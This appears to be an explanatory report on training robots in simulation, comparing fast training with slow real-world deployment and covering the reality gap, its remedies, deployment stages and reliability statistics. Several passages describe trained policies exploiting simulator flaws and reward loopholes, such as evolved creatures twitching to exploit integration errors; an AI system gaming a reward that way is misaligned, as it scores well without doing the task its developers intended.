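# Simulation-trained robots: how development timelines compare with real-world deployment

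## What simulation training is and what counts as deployment

Simulation training means teaching a robot a skill in a computer program that imitates the robot and its surroundings, then loading the result onto the physical machine. Engineers use it for robots that walk, fly, drive and handle objects. The training often takes only hours on one graphics processor, but the products built on it tend to take years and often arrive later than their makers said they would. It is hard to tell how much of that time simulation can save, partly because people use the word "deployed" for almost any stage of development.

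### What a simulator computes

A simulator is software that computes how the state of a robot and its surroundings (positions, speeds, joint angles) changes after an action, and what the robot's sensors would read in that state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes both computations as approximations.

The motion half works in small steps of time. Physics gives a rule, h, for how fast the state x is changing at any moment. Engineers can seldom solve such rules exactly, so the program advances the state a little at a time. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, start with the simplest recipe, Euler's method:

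x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt · h(x(t), t)

For example, a program might simulate a two-wheeled robot driving at 0.75 metres per second while turning at one radian per second, with a step Δt of a tenth of a second. At each step, the program moves the robot 7.5 centimetres along its current heading, then turns the heading by a tenth of a radian (about six degrees). The simulated path is a chain of short straight lines rather than the smooth curve a real robot would trace. Halving the step cuts the error in each step to roughly a quarter but doubles the number of steps, and every simulator involves some trade-off of this kind between accuracy and speed. A more elaborate method, fourth-order Runge-Kutta, evaluates the rule four times per step, and halving its step cuts the error per step about thirty-twofold.

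A simulation of a walking robot or a robot hand must model far more than this, including motors, friction, and contact between feet and ground or fingers and cup. In *Isaac Lab* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA describes a widely used simulator that combines a physics engine with rendered camera images, simulated laser scanners and models of the robot's motors. When a task needs vision, rendering the images usually takes more computing than the physics. The simulator's most realistic camera exhausted a graphics processor's memory at more than 48 simultaneous copies, while less demanding versions ran by the thousand.

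### Two ways to train a policy

A policy is the trained program that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and the robot runs it many times a second. Training means adjusting those numbers until the actions are good.

Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) defines it as learning to act so as to collect the largest total reward, where a reward is a score that the designer attaches to situations and actions. The total usually gives later rewards less weight, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a little below one. In one common family of methods, the policy runs through a whole attempt, and the training program adds up the reward and shifts the policy's adjustable numbers so that actions from high-scoring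 attempts become more likely and those from low-scoring attempts less likely. The early attempts are close to random. The policy must also keep trying actions that are currently unlikely, because otherwise training cannot establish whether they are better.

Writing a good reward is hard. A walking robot that earns points only for forward speed might learn to lunge and fall over because that scores well. Gammelli and colleagues list such accidental exploits among the reasons to use the other method, imitation learning, in which the policy copies demonstrations. The demonstrator may be a person steering the robot remotely or an existing control program. In the basic version, behaviour cloning, the training program takes recorded pairs of what the robot sensed and what the expert did, and adjusts the policy to make the expert's action as probable as possible in each recorded situation.

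In behaviour cloning, the policy's small mistakes carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it has nothing to copy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore concludes that closely matching the recorded actions does not guarantee success once the policy controls the robot.

Simulation is most closely associated with reinforcement learning, but developers also use it for imitation learning. NVIDIA's simulator can take a human demonstration, cut it into segments around the objects involved, shift the segments to fit new object positions and rejoin them. One recording can therefore yield a practically unlimited number of demonstrations. Developers also combine the two methods. They first use reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" policy that has access to the simulator's exact record of where everything is, which would not be available in a real kitchen.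 They then train a "student" that sees only camera images to imitate the teacher.

### Why developers train in simulation

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and expensive, and it breaks things. A simulated robot can fall ten thousand times without needing repairs, and the developer can restart it from exactly the same position each time.

The larger attraction of simulation is that many robots can train at once. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that simulation on graphics processors has cut training time from days or weeks on thousands of ordinary processor cores to hours on a single graphics card. The tools have also become easy to obtain. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a free package that installs with one command and simulates thousands of humanoid robots on one card.

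In NVIDIA's own measurements, with 16,384 simulated copies of a robot arm learning to open a cabinet drawer, eight graphics processors ran more than 1.6 million steps a second, including the learning. If we assume each step represents a fiftieth of a second, that would be almost nine hours of robot experience every second. Each arm would be running at only about twice real speed, so nearly all the gain comes from running so many at once. The drawer task used no cameras, and tasks with cameras run slower.

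These computing figures measure how fast simulated practice accumulates. Whether the robot is practicing the right thing depends on the reality gap, the set of differences between the simulated world and the real one.

### Training, testing and designing

A company that credits simulation with shortening its development could mean any of three activities, each of which affects a different part of the schedule. *On the use of simulation in robotics* (Choi, Crump and colleagues, 2020), which reports on a workshop of academic, industrial and government researchers, treats all three as separate opportunities.

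Training a policy is the use of simulation described so far. It shortens the time to a first working skill and can shorten every later round of retraining needed when a robot encounters something in the field that it cannot handle.

Testing measures how well a fixed policy performs. In simulation, a developer can stage a child running into the road or a failed motor as often as necessary without putting anyone at risk, and can repeat the identical event after each change to the software. This saves time later in a project, between software releases, but only to the extent that simulated scores predict physical ones. Using the same simulator for training and testing can also hide its errors, because a policy trained with the wrong friction will easily pass a test with the same wrong friction.

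The earliest use of simulation is in designing the machine or its workcell (the enclosed area where a factory robot works), sometimes before any hardware exists. Choi and colleagues give the example of a planetary rover. Changing its suspension in simulation can mean editing a few numbers in a file, while changing a physical prototype means rebuilding part of the vehicle. Simulation can therefore reduce the need for prototypes even if the robot runs on hand-written software and never learns anything.

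The workshop report strongly supported simulation but still called physical testing before deployment mandatory, so every schedule includes a portion that faster computing does not directly shorten.

### From simulated success to routine use

After a policy first succeeds in simulation, a robot product typically passes through five further stages.

- **Laboratory transfer:** the policy runs on a physical robot, in a room that its developers control.
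- **Public demonstration:** outsiders see the robot perform, live or on video, under conditions that the maker has chosen.
- **Pilot:** a few robots do the intended work at a customer's site or the maker's own, for a limited period and under close supervision.
- **Paid service:** a customer pays for the work itself and relies on it.
- **Operation at scale:** many robots work at many sites, with a level of human help that the business can afford.

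The order is not fixed. Some makers hold the demonstration first and do the laboratory work afterwards.

Researchers have built similar scales. Tang and colleagues grade published work from level 0 (tested only in simulation) to level 5 (used in a commercial product). Levels 1 and 2 cover limited and then varied laboratory conditions, and levels 3 and 4 cover confined and then varied real-world conditions. A later review, *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), uses much the same scale. The grade does not account for how hard the task is, so a simple product on sale ranks above an ambitious household robot in a laboratory.

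The research organisation Epoch AI grades tasks instead of papers. Its *Where Autonomy Works* uses five categories, from "early research stage" to "production deployment", the last of which requires proven economic value and adequate safety and quality. It placed assembling flat-pack furniture in the lowest category and picking varied items in a warehouse in the highest. The roboticists interviewed put the reliability of warehouse picking above 99%. Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt was rated in the middle, as "validated in lab", based on an uncut one-hour demonstration with about 95% accuracy at roughly a quarter of a human worker's speed.

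Neither ladder has a rung for public demonstrations, which are what most people see. This omission seems right because, as Epoch AI points out, most robot demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips, and a robot that appears to have mastered a task in one may perform it unreliably in use. Both ladders also put a first commercial product and a large fleet on the same top rung, although a long time can pass between the two.

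The word "deployed" can apply to every stage. Roboticists routinely use it for the first time a policy runs on hardware. Tang and colleagues, for example, describe walking policies that ran on a flat indoor floor as "deployed zero-shot in the real world", meaning with no further training on the physical robot. This is an honest use of the word, since software engineers ordinarily say they deploy a program whenever they install it somewhere.

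An invented example shows how this affects a timeline. Porter is a one-armed wheeled robot that fetches bins from warehouse shelves. All the dates below are also invented.

| Month | Stage | What has happened | A truthful announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulated success | The policy fetches bins in a digital copy of a customer's warehouse | "We have deployed Porter in a virtual warehouse" |
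| 4 | Laboratory transfer | One robot fetches bins from a test shelf | "We have deployed our policy on real hardware" |
| 10 | Public demonstration | Porter fetches twelve bins at a trade fair | "We have deployed Porter live, in front of thousands" |
| 20 | Pilot | Two robots work one aisle, with an engineer beside them | "We have deployed Porter at a customer's site" |
| 32 | Paid service | The customer pays per bin for six robots | "We have deployed Porter commercially" |
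| 54 | Operation at scale | 400 robots work in 30 warehouses | "We have deployed Porter across the industry" |

If the maker had promised in month 0 to deploy Porter within two years, the pilot would have been four months early, the first paid service eight months late, and operation at scale two and a half years late. People could accurately describe Porter as either early or late, so a deployment date is meaningful only if it specifies the stage.

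Porter also shows the limits of fast training. If simulation had cut the work before month 0 from six months to one day, every later date would have come about six months earlier. The period after month 0 would still have lasted 54 months, unless simulation also sped up the retraining and testing during that time.

Even knowing a robot's stage may not settle whether it counts as deployed, because definitions vary. Two regulators oversee driverless taxis in California, and each defines deployment differently. One of them, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), approved new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* defines deployment as operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. An earlier DMV draft tied the term to sale, lease, paid transport or use by members of the public. A company that carried its own staff for free, outside any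 testing programme, would be deploying under the final wording but arguably not under the draft.

The second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), licenses the passenger service, and the new DMV rules do not change its requirements, according to the law firm Covington in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Under CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, companies may charge for rides in a "deployment" but not in a "pilot". Both kinds of programme exist with and without a safety driver. A taxi with an employee ready to take the wheel can therefore count as deployed, while a car that gives free rides without a safety driver is still a pilot.

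Deployment in the strict sense, which is the one that matters to a customer, is routine use of a robot for real work or service, outside trials and demonstrations. Porter reaches it around month 32 if the customer depends on those six robots, and later if the customer is paying for an extended trial.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single body of evidence covers the whole path from simulator to routine use. Theory can explain why a policy that succeeds in simulation may fail on a robot, and can predict how many hours of trouble-free work are needed to show that a robot is reliable. Controlled experiments show whether a skill learned in simulation works on a physical robot, and how well. These experiments mostly cover the early stages and often provide little evidence. Tang and colleagues found that many papers described only one real-world trial. Studies that compare scores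 in simulation with scores on physical robots assess how useful simulation is as a test.

Evidence for the later stages comes from outside the laboratory. Fleet records show how often working robots crash, stop or need human help, though companies choose much of what they publish. Safety rules specify which physical tests a manufacturer must complete, however good its simulator is. Case reports on late programmes can suggest what caused a delay, but they over-represent famous failures and cannot show how common delays are. To measure that, researchers need to compare forecasts recorded in advance with what happened. This works only if the forecaster specified which stage they meant.

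## Theory: why a policy that succeeds in simulation can fail on a robot

Suppose a robot arm has to deliver a block to a mark on a table. It pushes the block up to 1 metre per second and lets go, and the block slides the rest of the way. Friction slows the block at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient (a number for how strongly two surfaces resist sliding) and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A block released at speed v slides a distance of

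d = v² / (2μg)

and its mass makes no difference. If the simulator assumes μ = 0.5, the block stops after about 10 cm, so a policy trained there comes to let go 10 cm before the mark. If the real table has μ = 0.3, the block slides about 17 cm and ends up 7 cm too far. One wrong number is enough to make the policy succeed every time in simulation and miss every time on the robot.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

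Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap into two main parts. The dynamics gap is the simulator's average error in predicting motion:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Here s is a state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is an action. T_sim(· | s, a) is the simulator's probability for each possible next state, and T_real gives the true probabilities. D is any measure of how much the two differ, and is zero when they match. E is the average over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. In one time step of a fiftieth of a second, the block slows from 1 metre per second to 0.90 in the simulator and to 0.94 on the real table.

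The perception gap makes the same comparison for sensors:

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

O(· | s) gives the probability of each possible sensor reading when the world is in state s. If the simulated camera always locates the block exactly but the real camera is a few millimetres off in poor light, this difference adds to the gap between simulation and reality.

The performance gap concerns one particular policy, π:

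G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

J(π) is the policy's average total reward. If the robot gets one point whenever the block stops within 2 cm of the mark, the sliding policy has J_sim = 1 and J_real = 0, so its performance gap is 1, the largest possible.

A different policy can eliminate the performance gap even if the simulator's friction is still wrong. The robot keeps its hand behind the block, pushes it at a tenth of a metre per second and stops when the camera shows the block at the mark. The block slides on by 1.0 mm in simulation and 1.7 mm in reality, and both count as successes. A simulator's error matters only if it changes the outcome of the policy's actions, which is why Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of the world unnecessary as well as unachievable. They cite research in which a model accurate mainly around high-scoring behaviour gave better control than a uniformly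 accurate one.

A policy can have a small performance gap and still be bad. One that lets go half a metre too early fails both in simulation and on the robot, so its gap is zero. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how far a policy's real score falls short of the best real score any policy could reach.

Small errors can also add up. One step after release, the simulated and real blocks are less than half a millimetre apart, but by the time both have stopped they are 68 mm apart. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) uses a general limit on this growth:

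| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ H²ε

where H is the number of steps in the task and ε is the simulator's error in a single step. Suppose each step can earn at most one point and ε is 0.001. A task of 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second, can then lose at most 10 of its 100 points. For a task of 1,000 steps the limit is 1,000 points, which is the entire score, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, and a policy that keeps checking its sensors and correcting itself can do far better, as the slow push does.

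### Where the errors come from

Contact between surfaces is a major source of error for any robot that handles objects. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computing time, simulators reduce contact to a few points or to something like a stiff spring. As a result, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, objects usually slip out of grasps that held in simulation. Insertion tasks can fail too. According to *Physical AI*, MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, lets objects overlap slightly to keep the calculation smooth. A tight-fitting part can therefore slide into place in simulation when the real part would jam.

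Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid and its joints as ideal, but real limbs bend and vibrate under load, and real gears have backlash, a little free play when they change direction. A policy trained on rigid bodies may behave unpredictably when the arm flexes or an object it handles is soft.

Simulated motors often deliver the commanded force instantly, while real ones take time to respond. The manufacturer's built-in control software may also filter or cap the command in ways the developer cannot inspect. The robot then moves late or jerkily, and at high speed it may become unstable because its position and speed have changed by the time each correction takes effect.

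Developers rarely simulate the battery. A real battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of power, which reduces the force they can produce. The size of the drop depends on the battery's temperature and age. A robot that needs full power for a sudden movement may therefore have less force available than it had in training.

Wear and heat develop after the robot has passed its tests. Joints loosen, materials lose stiffness, and motors and sensors behave differently as they warm up. The robot's performance then drifts, or new vibration appears, even though the software has not changed.

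Simulators commonly imitate sensor noise by adding a random error of fixed typical size to each reading. A real depth camera, which measures distance, produces images with holes at the edges of objects. Its errors also grow with range and persist from one image to the next, so averaging several images does not remove them. A policy can become tuned to the simulated noise and fail with a real camera.

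People are harder to simulate than any of these. Simulated people usually follow preset paths and react in a few basic ways, and a policy can come to depend on that. If every simulated pedestrian steps aside, for example, a delivery robot that never gives way will score well.

Even if a simulator models physics and sensors accurately, it can score a policy's behavior wrongly. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) therefore lists reward as a separate category, alongside states, actions and transitions between states. In an example from *Physical AI*, a simulated test passes a part that reaches the right depth but would not stay in place in a real fixture.

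### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training selects policies that score highly in simulation, and exploiting a flaw in the simulator can be the easiest way to score highly. These errors therefore do more harm than they would if they affected good and bad policies alike.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes cases of simulated creatures exploiting simulator errors. In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated swimming creatures by repeatedly selecting the fastest. The simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, whose errors grow when things move quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In a later project, simulated soft robots sank slightly into the floor between time steps. The program pushed them out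 again, and this push, which took no energy from the robots, carried them along the ground.

This does not require any intent on the part of the policy. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a statistical explanation, which they call simulation optimization bias. Imagine 1,000 candidate policies, each of which would succeed half the time on a real robot. The simulator misjudges each one at random by up to 20 percentage points in either direction. Training keeps the policy with the best simulated score, which will be close to 70%, but on the robot that policy still succeeds only half the time. The simulator was right on average, and picking the winner made the estimate too high. In symbols,

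E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, ξ for the physical properties of one possible world, and Ĵₙ for the average score over n simulated worlds. Training on more worlds tends to shrink the bias. Trying more candidates on the same few worlds makes it worse, so raw simulation speed does not solve the problem and can aggravate it.

A simulator that makes better predictions does not necessarily produce a policy that works. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a learned world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. This neural network predicts the robot's next state and takes the place of a hand-written simulator. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of the network on new data, trained walking policies inside them and tested those policies in a conventional physics simulator. All 18 copies predicted the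 test physics better than the original network did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. The study covered one gait on flat ground and used no physical robot, but it shows why a developer cannot judge a simulator by its short-term accuracy alone.

Developers can catch some exploits with little effort. *Physical AI* recommends replaying successful attempts with smaller time steps or slightly different contact settings and discarding any behaviour that stops working. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes making the search for exploits part of the simulator's training. One program searches for the policy whose simulated score is furthest from its real score, and another adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The method still needs real-world data to determine which simulated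 scores are wrong.

### What each remedy would do for the block

**System identification** means measuring the real robot and its surroundings and setting the simulator to match. An engineer slides the block a few times at a known speed, records the distance and calculates μ = v² / (2gd). The engineer then retrains the policy with the correct friction, and it learns to let go 17 cm before the mark. If the engineer measures 0.31 instead of 0.30, the block misses by only about half a centimetre.

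The cost is time on physical hardware, and a poor choice of measurement can waste that time. A grasp that never slips, *Physical AI* notes, reveals little about sliding friction. Different causes can also look the same. When a robot pushes a block and meets strong resistance, Aljalbout and colleagues point out, the block may be heavy, the table may be rough, or both. (Letting the block slide freely separates the two, since mass drops out of the formula.)

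A policy can also fail because the simulator leaves out part of the real mechanism, which more accurate measurements of the parts already modeled cannot fix. *Physical AI* describes a hypothetical fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the drawers keep jamming, although the same pull works in a simulated copy of the room. Engineers don't find the cause until they pull the drawers with a force-sensing gripper, which reveals a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. They then have to model both parts, fit their settings, retrain the policy and test it on other drawers. The retraining may be fast, but the rest of the work is not, and the next customer's kitchen may have a different part that the simulator lacks.

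**Domain randomization** reduces how much the developer has to measure. The developer varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training, so the policy has to work under many conditions. If the policy cannot infer the friction, it has to use one release point for all friction values. The table is based on the assumption that it uses the point that minimizes the largest miss.

| Friction values in training | Sliding distance from 1 m/s | Largest miss | Fastest release that keeps every miss within 1 cm |
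|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only, correctly measured | 17 cm | none | no limit |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10 to 17 cm | 3.4 cm | 0.54 m/s |
| 0.15 to 0.95 | 5 to 34 cm | 14.3 cm | 0.26 m/s |

The last column shows why randomizing too widely makes a policy cautious. To be accurate, the policy has to let go at a lower speed, and the wider the range, the lower that speed has to be. It then moves slowly even on a table where a fast slide would have worked.

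Too narrow a range also does harm. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking humanoid's typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with tuned ranges, 0.27 with wide ranges and 0.35 with narrow ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises developers of precise or fast robots to measure the important physics first and randomize only what remains uncertain. There is also a theoretical case for this advice. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the known guarantee for randomizing evenly over a set of candidate worlds weakens slightly faster than the cube of their number, so doubling the candidates makes it more than eight times weaker.

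Giving the policy a memory removes part of the trade-off. A policy that remembers what has just happened could nudge the block, see how far it slides, and choose a release point accordingly. Chen and colleagues proved that randomized training can then work without any real-world training data. In a task of H steps worth up to one point each, the policy's shortfall grows roughly like the square root of H. For 10,000 steps, that is about 100 points out of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee applies only if the real world is one of the simulated worlds or very close to one, which isn't true of the drawer with the unmodelled damper. The robot must also be able to get from any situation to any other, so the guarantee doesn't hold if a block can slide off the table and out of reach.

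**Co-training** means training one policy on a mixture of simulated and real data. Suppose the developers record 50 real deliveries, with a person steering the arm, and add 5,000 simulated ones. The arm releases the block 17 cm before the mark in the real recordings and 10 cm before it in the simulated ones. A policy that cannot distinguish the two will release the block somewhere in between and miss. If the simulated images look slightly different from the real ones, the policy can use the right release point for each and still learn from simulation what both have in common, such as how to approach the block from any angle.

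Experiments partly support this. *Physical AI* describes a controlled study of robots pushing objects across a surface. The best policies could distinguish simulated images from real ones, and a modest visual difference between the two helped. Adding simulated data multiplied success rates by two to seven when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. Co-training on simulated and real data therefore reduces the number of human demonstrations a developer needs, but each one still requires a robot and an operator.

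**Learning after deployment** would let the robot correct itself. After seeing the block slide 7 cm too far, it would let go earlier next time. It could adjust again if someone later polished the table. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that the other remedies assume developers can close the gap during training, even though friction, wear and delays keep changing afterwards.

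In *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation*, Arndt, Hazara and colleagues (2019) tested a task close to the block example, in which a robot arm used a floorball stick to hit a hockey puck towards a target on a surface of unknown friction. They randomized friction from 0.15 to 0.95 in simulation and argued that a single policy good across such a range might not exist. So they trained a policy to be easy to adjust with three rounds of 16 shots. In simulated tests, it did worse than an ordinary randomized policy before any adjustment but better afterwards. *Few-shot model-based adaptation in noisy conditions* (2020), which used the same equipment, reports the largest errors at low friction. This may be because the stopping point is more sensitive to μ when μ is low. By the sliding formula, for a release at 1 metre per second, misjudging μ by 0.01 moves the stopping point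 by about 2 cm when μ is 0.15, but by less than a millimetre when it is 0.95.

With this remedy, the robot makes its mistakes at the customer's site, where its experiments can break things or hurt someone. Behdin and colleagues offer two commercial successes, a code-completion service and the ride-hailing company Lyft, but a bad decision in either usually does little harm. Even so, Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Each update also changes the program that the developer tested before release, so the developer has to repeat some of that testing.

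### Which tasks should transfer first

These sources of error suggest that transfer should come earlier for robots that touch things only briefly and simply, and that can recover from mistakes. A flying robot touches nothing in normal operation. A walking robot's feet usually touch hard ground for a fraction of a second, and the next step can make up for a bad one. *Physical AI* cites a theoretical result on imitation learning that shows how much recovery matters. When a policy only copies recordings, its losses can grow with the square of the task's length. They grow only in proportion to the length if training also covers the situations that the policy itself gets into and a single mistake is easy to undo.

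Even among walking robots, how well a policy transfers from simulation should depend on the movement. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods based on the assumption that simulators are accurate for slow, stable gaits but not for highly dynamic ones. These methods search only movements that the simulator models accurately. They typically needed fewer than 25 trials on the physical robot, but they cannot find the faster, more dynamic gaits.

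Robot hands should be deployed later. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) explain that a hand makes many contacts at once, any of which may stick or slip, and that the outcome can depend on surface details too fine for the files that describe robots to simulators. They find the widest gap between simulation and reality with soft objects. A cloth can take an enormous number of shapes, its folds hide much of it from the camera, and its stiffness can't be seen. In the cloth experiments they review, increasing randomization helped least. Changing what the robot carried over from simulation worked better, for example transferring a single flinging motion instead of a complete policy. He and Xu caution that these experiments had no common benchmark, so nobody can rank the methods.

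Robots that work closely with people should also be late to reach real-world deployment, because there is no equation for how a person will move, and people change their behaviour in response to the robot.

Most of these surveys appeared after walking policies had already transferred well and handling had proved harder, so the order they give is partly an explanation of known results rather than a prediction. However, He and Xu also expect randomization alone to work less well for touch than for vision, and they know of no controlled study that has tested this.

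This theory cannot predict when a robot will be ready to deploy. To use the H²ε limit, a developer needs to measure ε by comparing the simulator with reality in situations where the robot does not yet work. The guarantees for randomization leave out constant factors, so they describe how losses grow with the length of a task but not how large the losses will be. For the block, the formula gives the overshoot to within a few millimetres once someone has measured the friction. A real product's schedule depends on how many different tables its customers own, how many drawers have a hidden damper, and how long engineers take to find each one, none of which the equations include.

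## Theory: how reliable a working robot must be and how long that takes to show

Porter, the invented warehouse robot, fetched twelve bins at a trade fair in month 10, but no customer paid for its work until month 32. Part of such a delay applies to any robot, however it was trained, because a working day contains far more steps than a demonstration, and rarer failures take more trials to measure.

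### From single steps to working days

Fetching one bin might take 20 steps, such as finding the shelf, lining up with it and closing the gripper. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent of each other, the whole fetch succeeds with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one fetch in five fails. Longer jobs fare worse. *Physical AI* gives the example of 50 steps at 98% each, which all succeed only about 36% of the time. For 99% of Porter's fetches to succeed, each step would have to work 99.95% of the time.

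Retries can make a robot much more reliable. If Porter noticed every failed step and tried it once more, with an independent 99% chance of success, a step would fail one time in 10,000 and the whole fetch would succeed 99.8% of the time. Real robots gain less, because they miss some failures and whatever spoiled the first attempt often spoils the second. A retry can also cause an error. *Physical AI* mentions a laboratory robot that restarts and repeats a liquid transfer it had already completed.

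The number of jobs a robot does matters as much as the length of each job. At 500 fetches a day, a robot that succeeds 82% of the time fails about 90 times a day, and one that succeeds 99% of the time fails five times. Even at 99.9%, it fails once every two days. In a pilot with two robots, that means one failure a day, which the engineer beside them can fix. With 400 robots in 30 warehouses, it means 200 failures a day, or six or seven in each building, and each building needs someone on hand to deal with them.

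### How the cost of a failure sets the standard

Whether a customer can live with those failures depends on what each intervention (any moment when a person has to help the robot) costs. Let s be the customer's saving on each fetch, after paying for the robot, and c the cost of one intervention. At a failure rate f, the customer gains s − fc per fetch on average, so the robot pays for itself only if

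f < s/c

The table assumes a saving of 10 cents per fetch. All the costs are invented.

| What a failure causes | Cost | Success rate needed to break even | Failures at that rate, at 500 fetches a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker spends five minutes freeing the robot | $2.50 | 96% | 20 a day |
| The robot ruins an item | $100 | 99.9% | one every two days |
| A production line stops | $1,000 | 99.99% | one every 20 days |

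The same robot could therefore be ready for one customer and years away for another. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an investor's essay, reports that warehouses want 99.9% reliability, while one global carmaker would accept 95% on a first deployment and improve it through manual tuning. The essay doesn't name these customers, so the figures only illustrate the range.

Slow recoveries also reduce how much work a robot does, which a success rate does not measure. *Habilis-β* (2026) therefore measures productivity and reliability separately for the neural network it presents, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The robot repeats its task for an hour, and testers record an intervention whenever it exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it.

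### The rule of three

Suppose a robot completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely, and say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that level. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

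p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If Porter's twelve fetches at the trade fair were all clean, the rule puts an upper limit of 25% on its failure rate (the exact figure is 22%), so the demonstration could not rule out a robot that fails one fetch in five. Using a slightly stricter convention, *Physical AI* calculates that twenty clean trials establish a success rate of only 83.2% or more. An hour without interventions, in a test like the one in *Habilis-β*, shows only that the average time between interventions is at least 20 minutes.

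A production line that loses $1,000 each time it stops needs a robot that fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 fetches. Showing this requires 30,000 fetches in a row without a failure, which takes one robot 60 days.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | One robot, 500 trials a day | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | under a day | under a day | under a day |
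| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days | under a day | under a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days | 6 days | under a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 16 years | 20 months | 60 days |

Laboratory experiments are much smaller than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, estimates that it takes about 100 real trials to measure a single success rate to within ten percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a promising policy from a poor one, but not a 99% success rate from 99.99%.

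A robot can also fail this test even if it is more reliable than the customer requires. One that fails once in 30,000 fetches is three times as reliable as required, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 fetches without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials, or 95 days, to support the same claim. A maker who wants to pass quickly therefore has to build a robot that is much more reliable than required.

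### Road deaths and the 275 million miles

The best-known version of this argument concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The human rate in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is treated as a trial, the rule of three means the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

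That calculation assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do have fatal crashes but are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars, and called for other methods too, including simulation and pilot studies.

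The argument is much weaker for more common events. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show a lower rate. The 100 cars would drive that far in about a month. Robotaxi fleets have also grown well beyond 100 cars since 2016.

Aerospace engineers had made the same case earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. The rule of three has since entered ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard sets the test distance at −ln(α) divided by the acceptable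 rate of hazardous events, where α is the accepted risk of passing an unsafe car. When α is 5%, −ln(α) is about 3.

Evidence gathered before road testing can change how many miles the test requires. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how many miles without a death would make an assessor 95% sure that a self-driving car was at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles. One who was only 10% confident of this would need 476 million.

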